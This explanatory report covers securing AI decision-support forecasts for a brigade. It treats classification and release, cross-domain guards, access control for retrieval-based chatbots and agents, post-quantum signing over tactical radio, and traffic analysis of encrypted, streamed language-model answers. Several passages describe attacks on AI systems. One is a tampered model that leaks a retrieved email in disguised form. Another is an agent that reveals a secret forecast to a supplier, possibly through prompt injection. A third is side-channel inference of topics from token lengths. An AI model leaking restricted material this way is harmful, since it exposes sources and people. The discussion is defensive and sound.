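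Checking every request lets the brigade withdraw access quickly. If the enemy captures a tablet at 0215 and an administrator cancels its access at 0220, a request at 0221 fails, but forecasts already stored on the tablet stay there. The check also needs current attributes, which a battalion cannot fetch while the enemy is jamming its link. The battalion can use a stored copy of them for a few hours, but it may then admit someone whose access the brigade has just cancelled.

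### One forecast in three versions

Suppose the 0200 forecast rests on three sources. The first is Secret imagery of bridging vehicles, which the brigade's own country, an ally and a coalition partner may all see. The second is a radio call that the ally intercepted, which is Top Secret and releasable only to the ally and the brigade's country. The third is a public weather report that suggests the river will be low enough to cross. The full forecast inherits the strictest of these restrictions, so it is Top Secret and only the ally and the brigade's country may see it. The intercepted call is the only reason the partner may not.

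| Recipient | What the recipient sees | Sources used | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade headquarters | 70% at A and 30% at B by 0500, with the image, the call and the river level | All three | Top Secret, own country and ally |
| Battalion at bridge A, cleared for Secret | "Crossing likely at A before 0500, possible at B" | All three, with no source mentioned | Secret, own country only |
| Partner's battalion at bridge B | "Crossing before 0500 more likely at A than at B" | Imagery and weather | Secret, all three countries |

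The battalion's version is possible because analysts can convey intelligence without revealing its sources, methods or the mission it supports, as the DoD manual explains. Deleting the quotation does not automatically lower the classification, since the conclusion still comes from Top Secret material. Someone with authority has to decide that this kind of conclusion, without its sources, is only Secret. Under the manual, a foreign government has that authority over its own information, so the example assumes that the ally agreed beforehand to let the brigade's own units see conclusions drawn from its intercepts.

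Using the word "likely" instead of a percentage also helps hide what caused a forecast to change. If the forecast rose from 60% to 70% two minutes after an enemy officer used the radio, anyone reading the percentages in the battalion's updates could guess that the call had caused the change. If "likely" covers both figures, the message stays the same. Sending updates at fixed times hides the connection further.

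The ally has not agreed to share anything with the partner, so the brigade runs the model again without the ally's intercepted call. The new forecast, 60% for bridge A, is less accurate but contains nothing from the ally. If imagery and weather alone had pointed to bridge B, the brigade would have been sending the partner a conclusion it believed was wrong. It would then have had to ask the ally for permission to share or warn the partner about both bridges without ranking them.

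### What a guard can check

The partner's battalion uses a separate network, so its version must pass through a cross-domain guard. This device inspects and filters information moving between networks with different classification levels. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets requirements for these devices and tests them before approval, under the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026).

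A guard works well on data with a fixed structure. Isode sells one that checks messages passing in one direction and can require their labels to match an approved list exactly. For the bridge forecast, a guard could also reject extra fields and require the bridge to be A or B, the likelihood to be one of four words and the time to be one of six half-hour periods. That leaves 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 possible forecasts, so each one conveys less than six bits of information. Malicious software could leak more information through a percentage such as 70.3182%, because the last digits could encode something else. The guard can round the figure or reject it.

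A paragraph from a language model has no such limits. A hundred words can convey hundreds of bits, and wording that looks harmless can reveal a secret. Suppose the model writes that the enemy "will be short of diesel until 0400". If diesel came up only in the intercepted call, the sentence exposes the interception. A filter that searches for "intercept" would miss that sentence, and it would also block a harmless order to intercept a truck.

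A second model could judge the text by its meaning, but the published results are not good enough for a guard. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton trained several models to classify declassified US government documents. The best was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than those behind current chatbots. It recognised just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower classification. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the human classifications were uncertain. Newer models may well do better, but decision support systems produce so much text that a guard that missed even one Top Secret message in twenty would leak regularly.

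The safest design lets the language model write freely for readers on its own network but sends only the fixed fields through the guard. The partner then does not receive useful qualifications, such as a warning that heavy rain would delay the crossing, unless an officer adds them by hand.

### Leaks to the wrong authorised user

Guards check data moving between networks, but within a network, an AI system can still reveal a secret to a user who is authorized to log in but not to see that secret.

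Many military chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a library for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. In one test from *RAGLeak* (2026), which used emails from the energy company Enron, a user asked for the dates of a golf tournament. The retrieved email contained the dates, but also several email addresses, a street address and telephone numbers. The normal model replied with only the dates, while a tampered model leaked most of the email in disguised form. This one example doesn't measure how often leaks would occur in routine use, but it shows that a correct, harmless answer is no evidence that the model had access only to harmless material.

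The server should therefore check permissions before the model receives a document, which is a much stronger protection than telling the model not to reveal certain passages. The check also has to cover everyone who will read the answer. If a brigade officer asks about bridge A in a chat room that includes the partner's liaison officer, a system that checks only the brigade officer's permissions may post the intercepted call for both to read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that such leaks happen in routine tasks like drafting emails, even without an attacker. It proposes fixed access checks for all participants, so that the model receives only documents that everyone in the conversation may read.

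*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that controls on retrieval commonly make systems slower, less useful or worse at finding the right documents. Access is even harder to control when a model is trained directly on secret documents. Ahmadi and colleagues compare retrieval to a librarian who looks things up, whereas training spreads a document across millions or billions of the model's internal values, making it hard to remove. The trained model should then have the same restrictions as its most sensitive training document, even when it answers unrelated questions.

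Copies in saved notes and logs are easier to overlook. An assistant with a shared memory may save a note that the brigade is worried about A "because of the call at 0140" and use it the next day in a reply to a battalion officer. A log of the partner's harmless forecast may also contain the full version, and the technicians who read logs may have no clearance for intercepts. Every saved note and log entry therefore needs to inherit its label from what the model read to produce it.

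AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can leak a prediction while doing what the user asked. Suppose an officer tells an agent to arrange fuel for the reserve. The agent reads the full forecast to find out when the vehicles will leave. It then emails a civilian supplier, saying the delivery is urgent because a crossing is expected at A. The agent was allowed to read the forecast and to send email, so neither step broke a rule. An enemy could also cause such a message with prompt injection.

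*Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) gives a precise rule for preventing this. Each person or system has a label listing the data it may receive, and an operation may move data from a sender to a receiver only if the receiver's label includes everything in the sender's. The supplier's label does not include forecasts, so an agent that has read a forecast may not email the supplier. The paper leaves security specialists to decide which operations move data. For an agent, these must include writing summaries, making search queries, saving notes and sending requests to other software.

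Applied strictly, this rule soon makes an agent useless, because once it has read Top Secret reports it can no longer send even a routine message to anyone with a lower clearance. Engineers usually address this by starting a new agent for each task and giving it only the documents that task requires. The fuel agent would receive a departure time and a quantity, but not the forecast. This approach also fits an April warning from NSA (2026) and its partner agencies that agents with too many permissions amplify the damage from a single compromise. They added that such systems are opaque, which makes responsibility hard to trace, so an investigator may struggle to work out which step released the secret.

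### The cost of withholding a forecast

Every restriction described so far can also stop the forecast from reaching a unit that needs it. Suppose the battalion at A has to hold the bridge until the reserve arrives. It succeeds 60% of the time if the crossing surprises it and 90% of the time if it has a warning. The forecast is right 70% of the time, so the brigade's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% if it keeps the forecast at headquarters. If it warns the battalion, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9 × (1 − r), where r is the added risk that the enemy reads the forecast and crosses at B instead.

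Sharing is better as long as r is below 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 33%. With an added risk of 10%, the chance of success is 57%, compared with 42% under secrecy. The limit is lower when the warning makes less difference. For a battalion that would hold in 88% of cases without the warning and 90% with it, sharing is worthwhile only if the added risk is below about 2%.

The calculation leaves out the lasting damage from exposing a source. That damage is the best argument for removing any mention of sources from a prediction before deciding how widely to share it. Most units can act on the conclusion without knowing the sources.

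US rules favour sharing more than their reputation suggests. The White House order requires an official in significant doubt between two classification levels to choose the lower one, and requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify for it. Congress also passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. But an officer who leaks a secret is easier to identify than one who withheld a warning, so cautious officers may share less than the rules allow. Incompatible systems cause delays even when everyone wants to share. *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240*, a blog post by Virtru, which sells data protection software, describes coalition users' frustration at having to run older network-based systems alongside newer ones that protect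 each item of data.

When someone's life is in imminent danger, the order allows an agency head or a designated official to disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify to receive it. They must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible and promptly tell whoever supplied the information about the disclosure. A brigade that expects to warn a partner about missiles or a sudden crossing should know before the battle who will hold this authority at any hour, and should have a short warning message ready that the guard will accept.

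## Encrypting and signing predictions sent over battlefield radio links

Once the brigade has decided who may see the 0200 forecast, it has to send the forecast over radio links that the enemy can record, jam and imitate. Encryption and signatures alone do not stop the enemy from replaying a recorded message, so the design starts with the message's contents.

### Building the message

The version for the battalion at bridge A might take up 300 bytes. The sizes in this table are illustrative.

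| Field | Example | Bytes | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "Crossing likely at A before 0500, possible at B", with map references | 208 | Confusion with a bridge A on another river |
| Confidentiality label | Code for Secret, own country only | 16 | Someone relabels the forecast for wider release |
| Sender and key number | Brigade decision support system, key 7 | 4 | Someone passes off another brigade's forecast as this one's |
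| Recipient | Battalion at bridge A | 4 | A recipient passes the signed forecast to another unit as if the brigade had sent it there |
| Model identifier | SHA-384 hash of the model file | 48 | Someone passes off a retired model's output as current |
| Time made | 0200 on 5 December 2026 | 8 | The enemy resends yesterday's forecast |
| Sequence number | 1,048 | 8 | The enemy repeats a message, or removes one unnoticed |
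| Expiry | One hour after the time made | 4 | The enemy holds a message back and delivers it late |

NATO's label standard uses XML, a wordy text format, and a full label can be longer than the forecast. The radio therefore sends a short code, and the receiver looks up the full label in a stored list. The model identifier is only as trustworthy as the software that fills it in, but it also lets the headquarters trace and withdraw every forecast from a model if developers later find a fault in it.

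The brigade's computer then protects the message in two steps. Let H be the sender and key number, and P the other 296 bytes. The computer first signs everything, where ‖ means joining two strings:

σ = Sign(private key, H ‖ P)

It then encrypts P together with the signature σ:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, H, P ‖ σ)

K is a key that the sender and receiver share. N is a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. C is the encrypted text and T is the tag. The radio sends H, N, C and T. H travels unencrypted because the receiver needs it to choose the right keys, but T covers H, so the receiver can detect any change to it.

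The signature is encrypted along with the forecast because an enemy could use an unencrypted signature to test guesses. The guard described earlier lets through only 48 possible forecasts for the partner's battalion, and the brigade's public key is not secret. An eavesdropper who could predict the other fields could therefore check each possible forecast against the signature until one matched.

### What the receiver checks

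The receiving computer works through its checks in this order:

1. It reads H and discards the message if it does not know the key or has orders to stop trusting it.
2. It checks the tag and decrypts the message. This shuts out anyone without K, and it is quick, so a flood of junk does not tie up the computer with slower checks.
3. It verifies the signature and confirms that this key may sign forecasts. A battalion radio that holds K can make a valid tag, but it cannot pass this check.
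4. It confirms that the message names this unit as a recipient and that the label allows the unit to see it.
5. It compares the model identifier with a list of approved models.
6. It compares the time made and the expiry with its own clock.
7. It checks that the sequence number is new, and records it.

The receiver must record each message's number last, after verifying the message. Otherwise, one forged message numbered four billion would make it treat every later forecast as old.

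Radio messages often arrive out of order, so a receiver that accepted only rising numbers would discard genuine messages. Engineers usually solve this with a sliding window. The receiver records the highest number so far and which of the 64 before it have arrived. It accepts each missing number in that range once and rejects anything older. A late forecast goes into the log but does not replace a newer one on the commander's screen. If messages 1,048 and 1,050 arrive without 1,049, the battalion can ask for the missing message, although it cannot tell whether jamming or a hill blocked it.

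Suppose the system sent a genuine forecast for bridge A at 0200 yesterday, with an expiry of 0300. Tonight the enemy plans to cross at B and retransmits the recording at 0205. The signature is valid, but the recording fails the sixth check because the forecast expired more than 23 hours ago. If the battalion's clock is a day slow, the old sequence number still fails the seventh check. If the brigade changes K every day, the battalion cannot decrypt the recording with today's key.

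An enemy who controls a relay could also hold back tonight's forecast and pass it on at 0400, when new reports favour B. The battalion has never seen that sequence number, so only the expiry time stops the attack. If the expiry time is short, however, a battalion that loses its link soon has no current forecast. The brigade can send a fresh message every half hour even when nothing has changed, so that the battalion knows something is wrong if it hears nothing for an hour.

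### The algorithms US policy requires

A June 2026 White House memorandum made a policy called CNSSP-15 the commercial cryptographic standard for US national security systems. The policy requires a set of algorithms called CNSA 2.0, which NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists.

| Job | Algorithm | Use in the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
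| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Hides the forecast and its signature |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 | Lets two radios set up K |
| Signing | ML-DSA-87 | Signs the forecast |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Identifies the model file |
| Signing software and firmware only | LMS or XMSS | Signs updates to the radio's own software |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers and which cryptographers believe can withstand attacks by quantum computers. They replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break at any practical key size. The previous suite, CNSA 1.0, included elliptic-curve signatures using the P-384 curve.

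CNSSP-15 does not cover every radio. High-grade military equipment follows separate rules, and the NSA certifies it and supplies its keys. A brigade may well sign a forecast with software that uses the public algorithms, then send it over such a radio.

The CNSA 2.0 timetable has three dates, all of which allow exceptions. New acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027. By 31 December 2030, owners must phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0, and by 31 December 2031, use of the new algorithms becomes mandatory. The *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, repeats the last two dates and includes tactical radios and data links in the equipment to upgrade or replace. The signing infrastructure is not ready yet. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a slide presentation on NSA's rules, Stern (2026) expects the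 department to set up a quantum-resistant root, the top authority for its certificates, in 2027.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their shift to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Retrofitting encryption is slow, as the Pentagon found when militants in Iraq watched its drone video. A radio that will be used for twenty years therefore needs enough memory and processing power to run algorithms that nobody has chosen yet.

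NSA issued the advisory after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but it has not named the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that P-384 might be safe as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of its listed algorithms as broken, and that US national security systems were not allowed to use them anyway. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes NSA's recommendation to use "the strongest approved classical options" on equipment without post-quantum settings. A brigade with older radios can therefore keep signing with P-384 for now, but should not buy a new system that depends on it.

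### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

Two radios that share no secret can still agree on K by exchanging public-key messages over the air. An eavesdropper can record the exchange but cannot work out K from it with today's computers. If the exchange used elliptic curves, a large enough quantum computer could. The enemy can therefore store the exchange and the encrypted messages that follow, then compute K and decrypt them once it has such a machine. NSA believes adversaries are already collecting traffic for this purpose. It does not know when a suitable quantum computer will exist, and experts disagree widely.

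Quantum computers help much less against symmetric encryption such as AES than against public-key encryption, and NSA considers 256-bit AES keys safe. If an officer loads K into both radios by cable before the mission, an enemy has no public-key exchange to record and later break with a quantum computer.

Later decryption matters only for information that is still sensitive by then, such as the source of an intercepted call. A single key may protect a whole day's traffic, so the brigade should judge the risk by whichever information sent under that key will stay sensitive longest.

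An enemy who breaks a signing key in 2040 cannot use it to mislead a commander in 2026. As IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains, forgery is a danger while receivers still trust the key. Encryption is therefore more urgent for a brigade that has to choose, but switching to new signatures takes longer to protect the network. Stern compares the two in a network where 99% of devices have switched. If both ends of a link must be quantum-resistant, about 98% of communications are safe, since 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. Authentication gains almost nothing, because an attacker can use any of the remaining 1% to pose as any other device. The network is not safe until receivers stop accepting the old credentials.

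The replacement algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use lattices with a repeating structure to keep keys short. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, judged it far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The speed-up grows with the size of each structured component, but the standards fix that size at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Cryptographers expect better versions of the attack, and nobody knows whether these will threaten the standards. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said on 3 December that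 it remained confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break each of them. NSA generally advises against hybrids for its systems. It argues that products fail more often through faulty implementation or configuration than through broken algorithms, so extra complexity can weaken them. Adding P-384 to ML-DSA-87 would lengthen the signature by only 2%, so bandwidth is hardly a factor in the choice for signatures. NSA's argument is strongest for a brigade with few technicians. Both CIRG and NSA recommend designs that let the owner replace an algorithm quickly.

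### The cost at 9,600 bits per second

A link at 9,600 bits per second carries 1,200 bytes per second, so the 300-byte forecast takes 0.25 seconds without protection.

| Protection | Bytes added | Time added | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 s |
| Authenticated encryption | 28 | 0.02 s | 0.27 s |
| Authenticated encryption and P-384 signature | 124 | 0.10 s | 0.35 s |
| Authenticated encryption and ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,655 | 3.88 s | 4.13 s |

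The 28 bytes are a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, the usual sizes for AES in GCM, an authenticated mode that NIST specifies in SP 800-38D. Under NIST's FIPS 186-5, a P-384 signature is two 48-byte numbers, and these 96 bytes add 0.08 seconds. Project Eleven's *ML-DSA*, an entry in a registry of post-quantum algorithms, lists an ML-DSA-87 signature at 4,627 bytes, the same as FIPS 204. Sending that signature alone takes 3.86 seconds. These figures exclude the radio's headers, error correction and the wait for a turn to transmit.

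A four-second delay is tolerable for a forecast that is good for an hour, but limited capacity is a greater problem. With no other traffic, the channel could carry about 13,000 encrypted forecasts an hour, but only about 870 with ML-DSA-87 signatures. The brigade also needs the channel for orders, position reports and calls for help.

Packet loss is a further disadvantage of larger signatures. If the radio sends packets of up to 650 bytes and loses 5% of them at random, a forecast with a P-384 signature fits in one packet and arrives 95% of the time. The same forecast with an ML-DSA-87 signature needs eight packets, and all eight arrive on the first attempt only 66% of the time (0.95^8).

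Setting up keys over the air is slower still. A certificate containing an ML-DSA-87 public key (2,592 bytes) and the issuing authority's signature exceeds 7,200 bytes and takes six seconds to send. An ML-KEM-1024 exchange needs 1,568 bytes in each direction and takes about 22 seconds if both radios also send a certificate and a signature. Loading the certificates beforehand cuts this to about 10 seconds.

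FN-DSA is a post-quantum algorithm with smaller signatures, roughly 1,300 bytes at the highest security level, which take just over a second to send. NSA does not expect to approve it because it seems more prone to implementation errors that could weaken security. NSA also rejects the Ascon family of lightweight ciphers, which targets a much lower security level than AES-256. NSA tells system owners to consult the agency early if the approved algorithms are too slow for a mission.

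### One signature for 64 forecasts

A hash tree lets a computer sign many messages with one signature. The computer hashes each of 64 messages with SHA-384, which gives 64 values of 48 bytes each. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair to get 32 values, then repeats the process until one value, the root, is left, and signs only that.

Each message travels with the six hashes that the receiver needs to reach the root, one for each level. The receiver hashes the message, combines the result with the first of the six, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final value matches the signed root, the message was in the batch and nobody has changed it. The cost per message is a 64th of the signature plus six hashes:

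4,627 / 64 + 6 × 48 = 72 + 288 = 360 bytes

That takes 0.30 seconds instead of 3.86. Larger batches spread the signature over more messages but need more hashes per message, so increasing the batch size soon stops saving time. The last column below is based on one prediction every ten seconds.

| Messages in the batch | Bytes per message | Time per message | Wait for the first message |
|---|---|---|---|
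| 1 | 4,627 | 3.86 s | None |
| 8 | 722 | 0.60 s | 1 min 10 s |
| 16 | 481 | 0.40 s | 2 min 30 s |
| 32 | 385 | 0.32 s | 5 min 10 s |
| 64 | 360 | 0.30 s | 10 min 30 s |
| 128 | 372 | 0.31 s | 21 min 10 s |

Of these batch sizes, 64 adds the fewest bytes, but 32 adds only 25 bytes more and halves the wait. A brigade that makes 300 predictions a day would need about five hours to collect 64, and the bridge forecast would have expired by then. Hash trees therefore suit bulk data such as vehicle identifications. An urgent forecast should have its own signature or go into a batch that is signed after a short time limit, even if the batch isn't full.

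Batching also makes all 64 messages depend on one signature. That signature takes eight packets, so at the same 5% packet loss there is a 34% chance that at least one is missing and the battalion can't verify any of the messages until the radio resends it. Sending the signature twice reduces that chance to about 2% and raises the overhead from 360 to 433 bytes per message. A receiver that gets all 64 messages could rebuild the tree without the extra hashes, which would reduce the overhead to 72 bytes per message, but losing a single message would then prevent it from verifying any of the batch.

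The six hashes can also leak information. One of them is the hash of a neighbouring message that the recipient may not be authorised to read. If that message has only 48 possible contents, the recipient can hash all 48 and see which one matches. Adding a random 32-byte value to every message before hashing prevents this and adds another 0.03 seconds. The NSA's published list of approved methods includes the hash and the signature but not this way of combining them, so the brigade's supplier would still need approval for the design.

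### Shared keys and signatures

The tag from authenticated encryption adds almost no overhead, but it isn't enough on its own, because any unit that holds the shared key K could forge a forecast. Forecasts also need a signature, which only the brigade's own system can produce. The recipient can use the signature as evidence to convince a third party of who signed, as Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues (2024) note in the record for FIPS 204. Investigators could use that evidence after a strike on the wrong place.

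A brigade can get part of this benefit without signatures by sharing a separate key with each unit and attaching one tag per unit to each forecast. For forty units, the 16-byte tags total 640 bytes and take 0.53 seconds to send. One unit cannot forge a forecast to another because it lacks the other unit's key. The tags use less radio time than an ML-DSA-87 signature for up to 289 recipients. But a tag cannot prove to an outsider that the brigade sent the forecast, because the receiving unit could have made the tag itself.

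US policy on keys loaded in advance has tightened. In 2024 NSA preferred them, in the near term, to post-quantum algorithms that had not passed validation. Under the Department of War's 2026 strategy, they no longer count as fully quantum-resistant, except in high-assurance devices with keys from NSA's own system. The strategy calls for phasing out most others by the end of 2030, with an exemption for some arrangements that date from before 2010. A brigade's high-assurance radios can therefore still use preloaded keys, but new commercial tablets generally cannot.

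For the most urgent messages, the sender can use both methods in turn. A missile warning goes out with its tag in 0.27 seconds, and the signature follows about four seconds later. Until the signature arrives, the screen shows that the warning came from someone with the group key. Troops can take cover during that time.

### Reused nonces and wrong clocks

AES in GCM generates its stream of secret bits, S, from the key and the nonce. If a radio uses the same pair for two messages, it produces the same S for both, so that:

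C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ S) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

An enemy who knows or guesses the first message can then read the second, up to the length of the first. Forecasts in a fixed format are easy to guess. Repeating a nonce in GCM can also reveal enough to forge authentication tags, although the signature would still expose a false forecast.

Repeated nonces are more likely to come from restarts or shared keys than from a mathematical flaw. A radio may lose power and start counting from 1 again, or two radios with the same key may both start from 1. One remedy is to build the 12-byte nonce from a 4-byte device number and an 8-byte counter, and to save the next counter value before transmitting. If a radio cannot confirm its last counter value after a restart, it should wait for a new key.

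A receiver whose clock is two hours slow will accept a forecast that expired at 0300 until 0500, and one whose clock is two hours fast will reject every genuine forecast. Ordinary drift is harmless here, since even a poor quartz clock that gains or loses 100 parts per million is only about nine seconds off after a day. The dangerous errors are sudden ones, which happen when a dead battery resets the date or the enemy imitates satellite navigation signals to feed the radio a false time. A receiver can reject any jump of more than a few seconds until an officer confirms it. It can also do without a clock by sending the brigade a random number to include in a signed reply. A unit keeping radio silence to avoid detection cannot do this, so it has to rely on its clock and the sequence numbers.

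### When the enemy captures a radio

The brigade can only limit how much traffic a captured radio unlocks, and for how long.

A brigade can protect past traffic by replacing the key every hour with a hash of the old one, K₂ = Hash(K₁), and deleting K₁. An enemy who captures the radio in the second hour finds K₂ but cannot reverse the hash to recover K₁. Earlier messages stay secret as long as the radio has also deleted its decrypted copies. This does not protect future traffic, because the enemy can compute K₃ from K₂.

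Suppose the enemy captures a radio at 0215, the battalion reports it missing at 0240, and every other unit has a new key by 0310. For those 55 minutes, the enemy can read anything the brigade encrypts with the old key. Until the brigade has replaced that key, the headquarters should avoid sending anything that reveals the reserve's position.

The brigade cannot encrypt the new key under the old one, since the captured radio would decrypt it too. It has to send a separate copy to each of the remaining 39 radios. If each radio already shares an individual key with headquarters, a copy is about 60 bytes and sending all 39 takes two seconds. With ML-KEM-1024, a copy is about 1,630 bytes and sending all 39 takes 53 seconds. Signing the announcement adds another four seconds. These times are short compared with the 25 minutes that passed before anyone reported the loss, so regular radio checks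 may help more than faster cryptography.

The brigade must also revoke the captured radio's certificate, so that other units stop accepting its signatures. A battalion behind a hill or under jamming may not receive the revocation list for hours. Certificates that expire after 24 hours limit the danger even if nobody notices the loss, but a unit cut off for a day loses its own credentials when it most needs help. As a compromise, the brigade can give short-lived certificates to the tablets and radios most exposed to capture, and longer-lived ones to the headquarters system that signs forecasts. If the enemy captures that system, every unit has to stop trusting its key immediately, so each should hold a reserve public key whose private half the brigade stores elsewhere.

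### Rejecting or flagging a message

When a check fails, the computer can reject the message or show it with a warning. The choice should depend on which check failed.

If a message has a bad tag, its contents cannot be trusted, and the computer should discard it without showing any of the decrypted text. The computer should log the failure, because a run of bad tags may indicate an attack or, more often, a radio that missed a key change. A valid tag with a false signature is more serious because it suggests that someone with the group key is forging forecasts. The computer should withhold the forecast and alert a security officer. If the signature has not fully arrived, the computer can show the forecast as "unconfirmed" while the radio requests the missing packets. It should keep expired forecasts in the log, where analysts can consult them as history.

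Frequent warnings lose their effect. If staff receive 300 messages a day and 1% fail a check for innocent reasons, they see about 90 harmless warnings a month and may ignore a genuine one. Officials reportedly ignored repeated built-in warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The software should therefore require a second step, such as a call to the headquarters over another link, before anyone can act on a flagged level 3 prediction.

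The computer should sound the alarm for a missile warning even if the signature is missing, because troops who take cover after a false warning lose a few minutes, whereas troops who ignore a true one may die. It should never accept an unsigned all-clear. An enemy with a stolen group key could send false alarms all night, so after two or three unsigned warnings with no missile, the headquarters should change the key and check with its radar operators by voice.

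## What encrypted AI traffic still reveals

An enemy who cannot decrypt or forge the 0200 forecast can still record when the brigade sent it, how long it was and in which direction it travelled. Drawing conclusions from such records is called traffic analysis. Armies practised it long before computers, but language models give an eavesdropper more information because many of them send their answers piece by piece.

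### Why streamed answers leak more

Authenticated encryption hides the words of a message but adds a fixed number of bytes, 28 in the radio design above. Anyone who records the encrypted message can subtract 28 bytes to find the original length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, reveals message length in the same way.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chat software streams the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. Suppose the model answers "Crossing likely at A" and each word, with the space before it, is one token. The four encrypted messages are 36, 35, 31 and 30 bytes long, so the eavesdropper learns that the tokens have 8, 7, 3 and 2 characters. "Crossing possible at B" would give token lengths of 8, 9, 3 and 2.

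If the server sent each answer as one block, the eavesdropper would see only a total of 48 or 50 bytes. Many sentences have 20 characters, but far fewer divide into pieces of 8, 7, 3 and 2 characters. The eavesdropper cannot tell A from B by size in this example, because both letters take one byte. But a longer answer would usually name different roads and units for each bridge, and those names differ in length.

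The time between messages also reveals something about the text. Some servers draft several tokens at once and then check them, so predictable passages arrive faster than less predictable ones.

In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers then defeated that attack by padding their messages or putting several tokens in each one. Newer attacks use more clues or try to learn only the topic.

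### Finding ten questions among 100,000

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could detect one topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded all the encrypted replies. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the messages, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

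Two measures of such a classifier are precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of the watched conversations that it catches. Making the classifier more cautious usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both, with 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. McDonald and Bar Or report an area above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%.

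Almost half of the recorded conversations were on the watched topic, an unrealistic share for a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms.

A headquarters network that carries 100,000 questions a day, 10 of them about the enemy's crossing, would have the same ratio. At 10% recall and 100% precision, an eavesdropper would detect about one of those 10 each day, with no false alarms.

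That projection is based on a small sample. The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, none of which set off an alarm. If one had, that error rate would produce about 43 false alarms a day at the headquarters, and precision would fall to 2.3%. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 conversations, the true error rate could be high enough to produce about 130 a day, at the usual 95% confidence level.

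An eavesdropper can partly make up for false alarms by tracking which unit each alarm comes from. Suppose all ten questions about the crossing come from one brigade, which asks 500 questions a day, and one unrelated conversation in 2,300 sets off an alarm. The brigade would then set off two or more alarms on about 2% of ordinary days, but on about 34% of days when it asks the ten questions. Two alarms would not be proof, but the enemy could use them to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone.

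The background questions probably made the classifier's task easier, because questions about rainbows or coding courses have little in common with questions about money laundering. On a brigade's network, the classifier would have to separate questions about an enemy crossing from questions about friendly crossings, bridge repairs and river levels. The experiment did not test topics this similar. But accuracy was still rising as McDonald and Bar Or added training data, so an eavesdropper with more recordings might do better.

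The data predate the defences that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced between August and October 2025. Other providers declined or did not reply. The scores therefore show what unprotected streaming can reveal, not how much today's services leak.

### Identifying the model and its task

An eavesdropper may also want to know which model a headquarters uses, because that helps in choosing an attack on the model. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, recording 60,000 conversations. The paper's abstract reports 97.7% accuracy in identifying the model and 76.7% in identifying which of six kinds of prompt was used, such as summarising, writing code or solving a logic puzzle.

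The detailed results are slightly lower. Accuracy was 95.7% for identifying the model, against 10% for guessing. Using only the model's replies, it was 67.4% for identifying the kind of prompt, against 17% for guessing. The length of the request alone identified the kind of prompt with 52% accuracy, because someone who wants a summary usually has to send the text. A staff officer who uploads a long report and gets a short reply gives the same clue.

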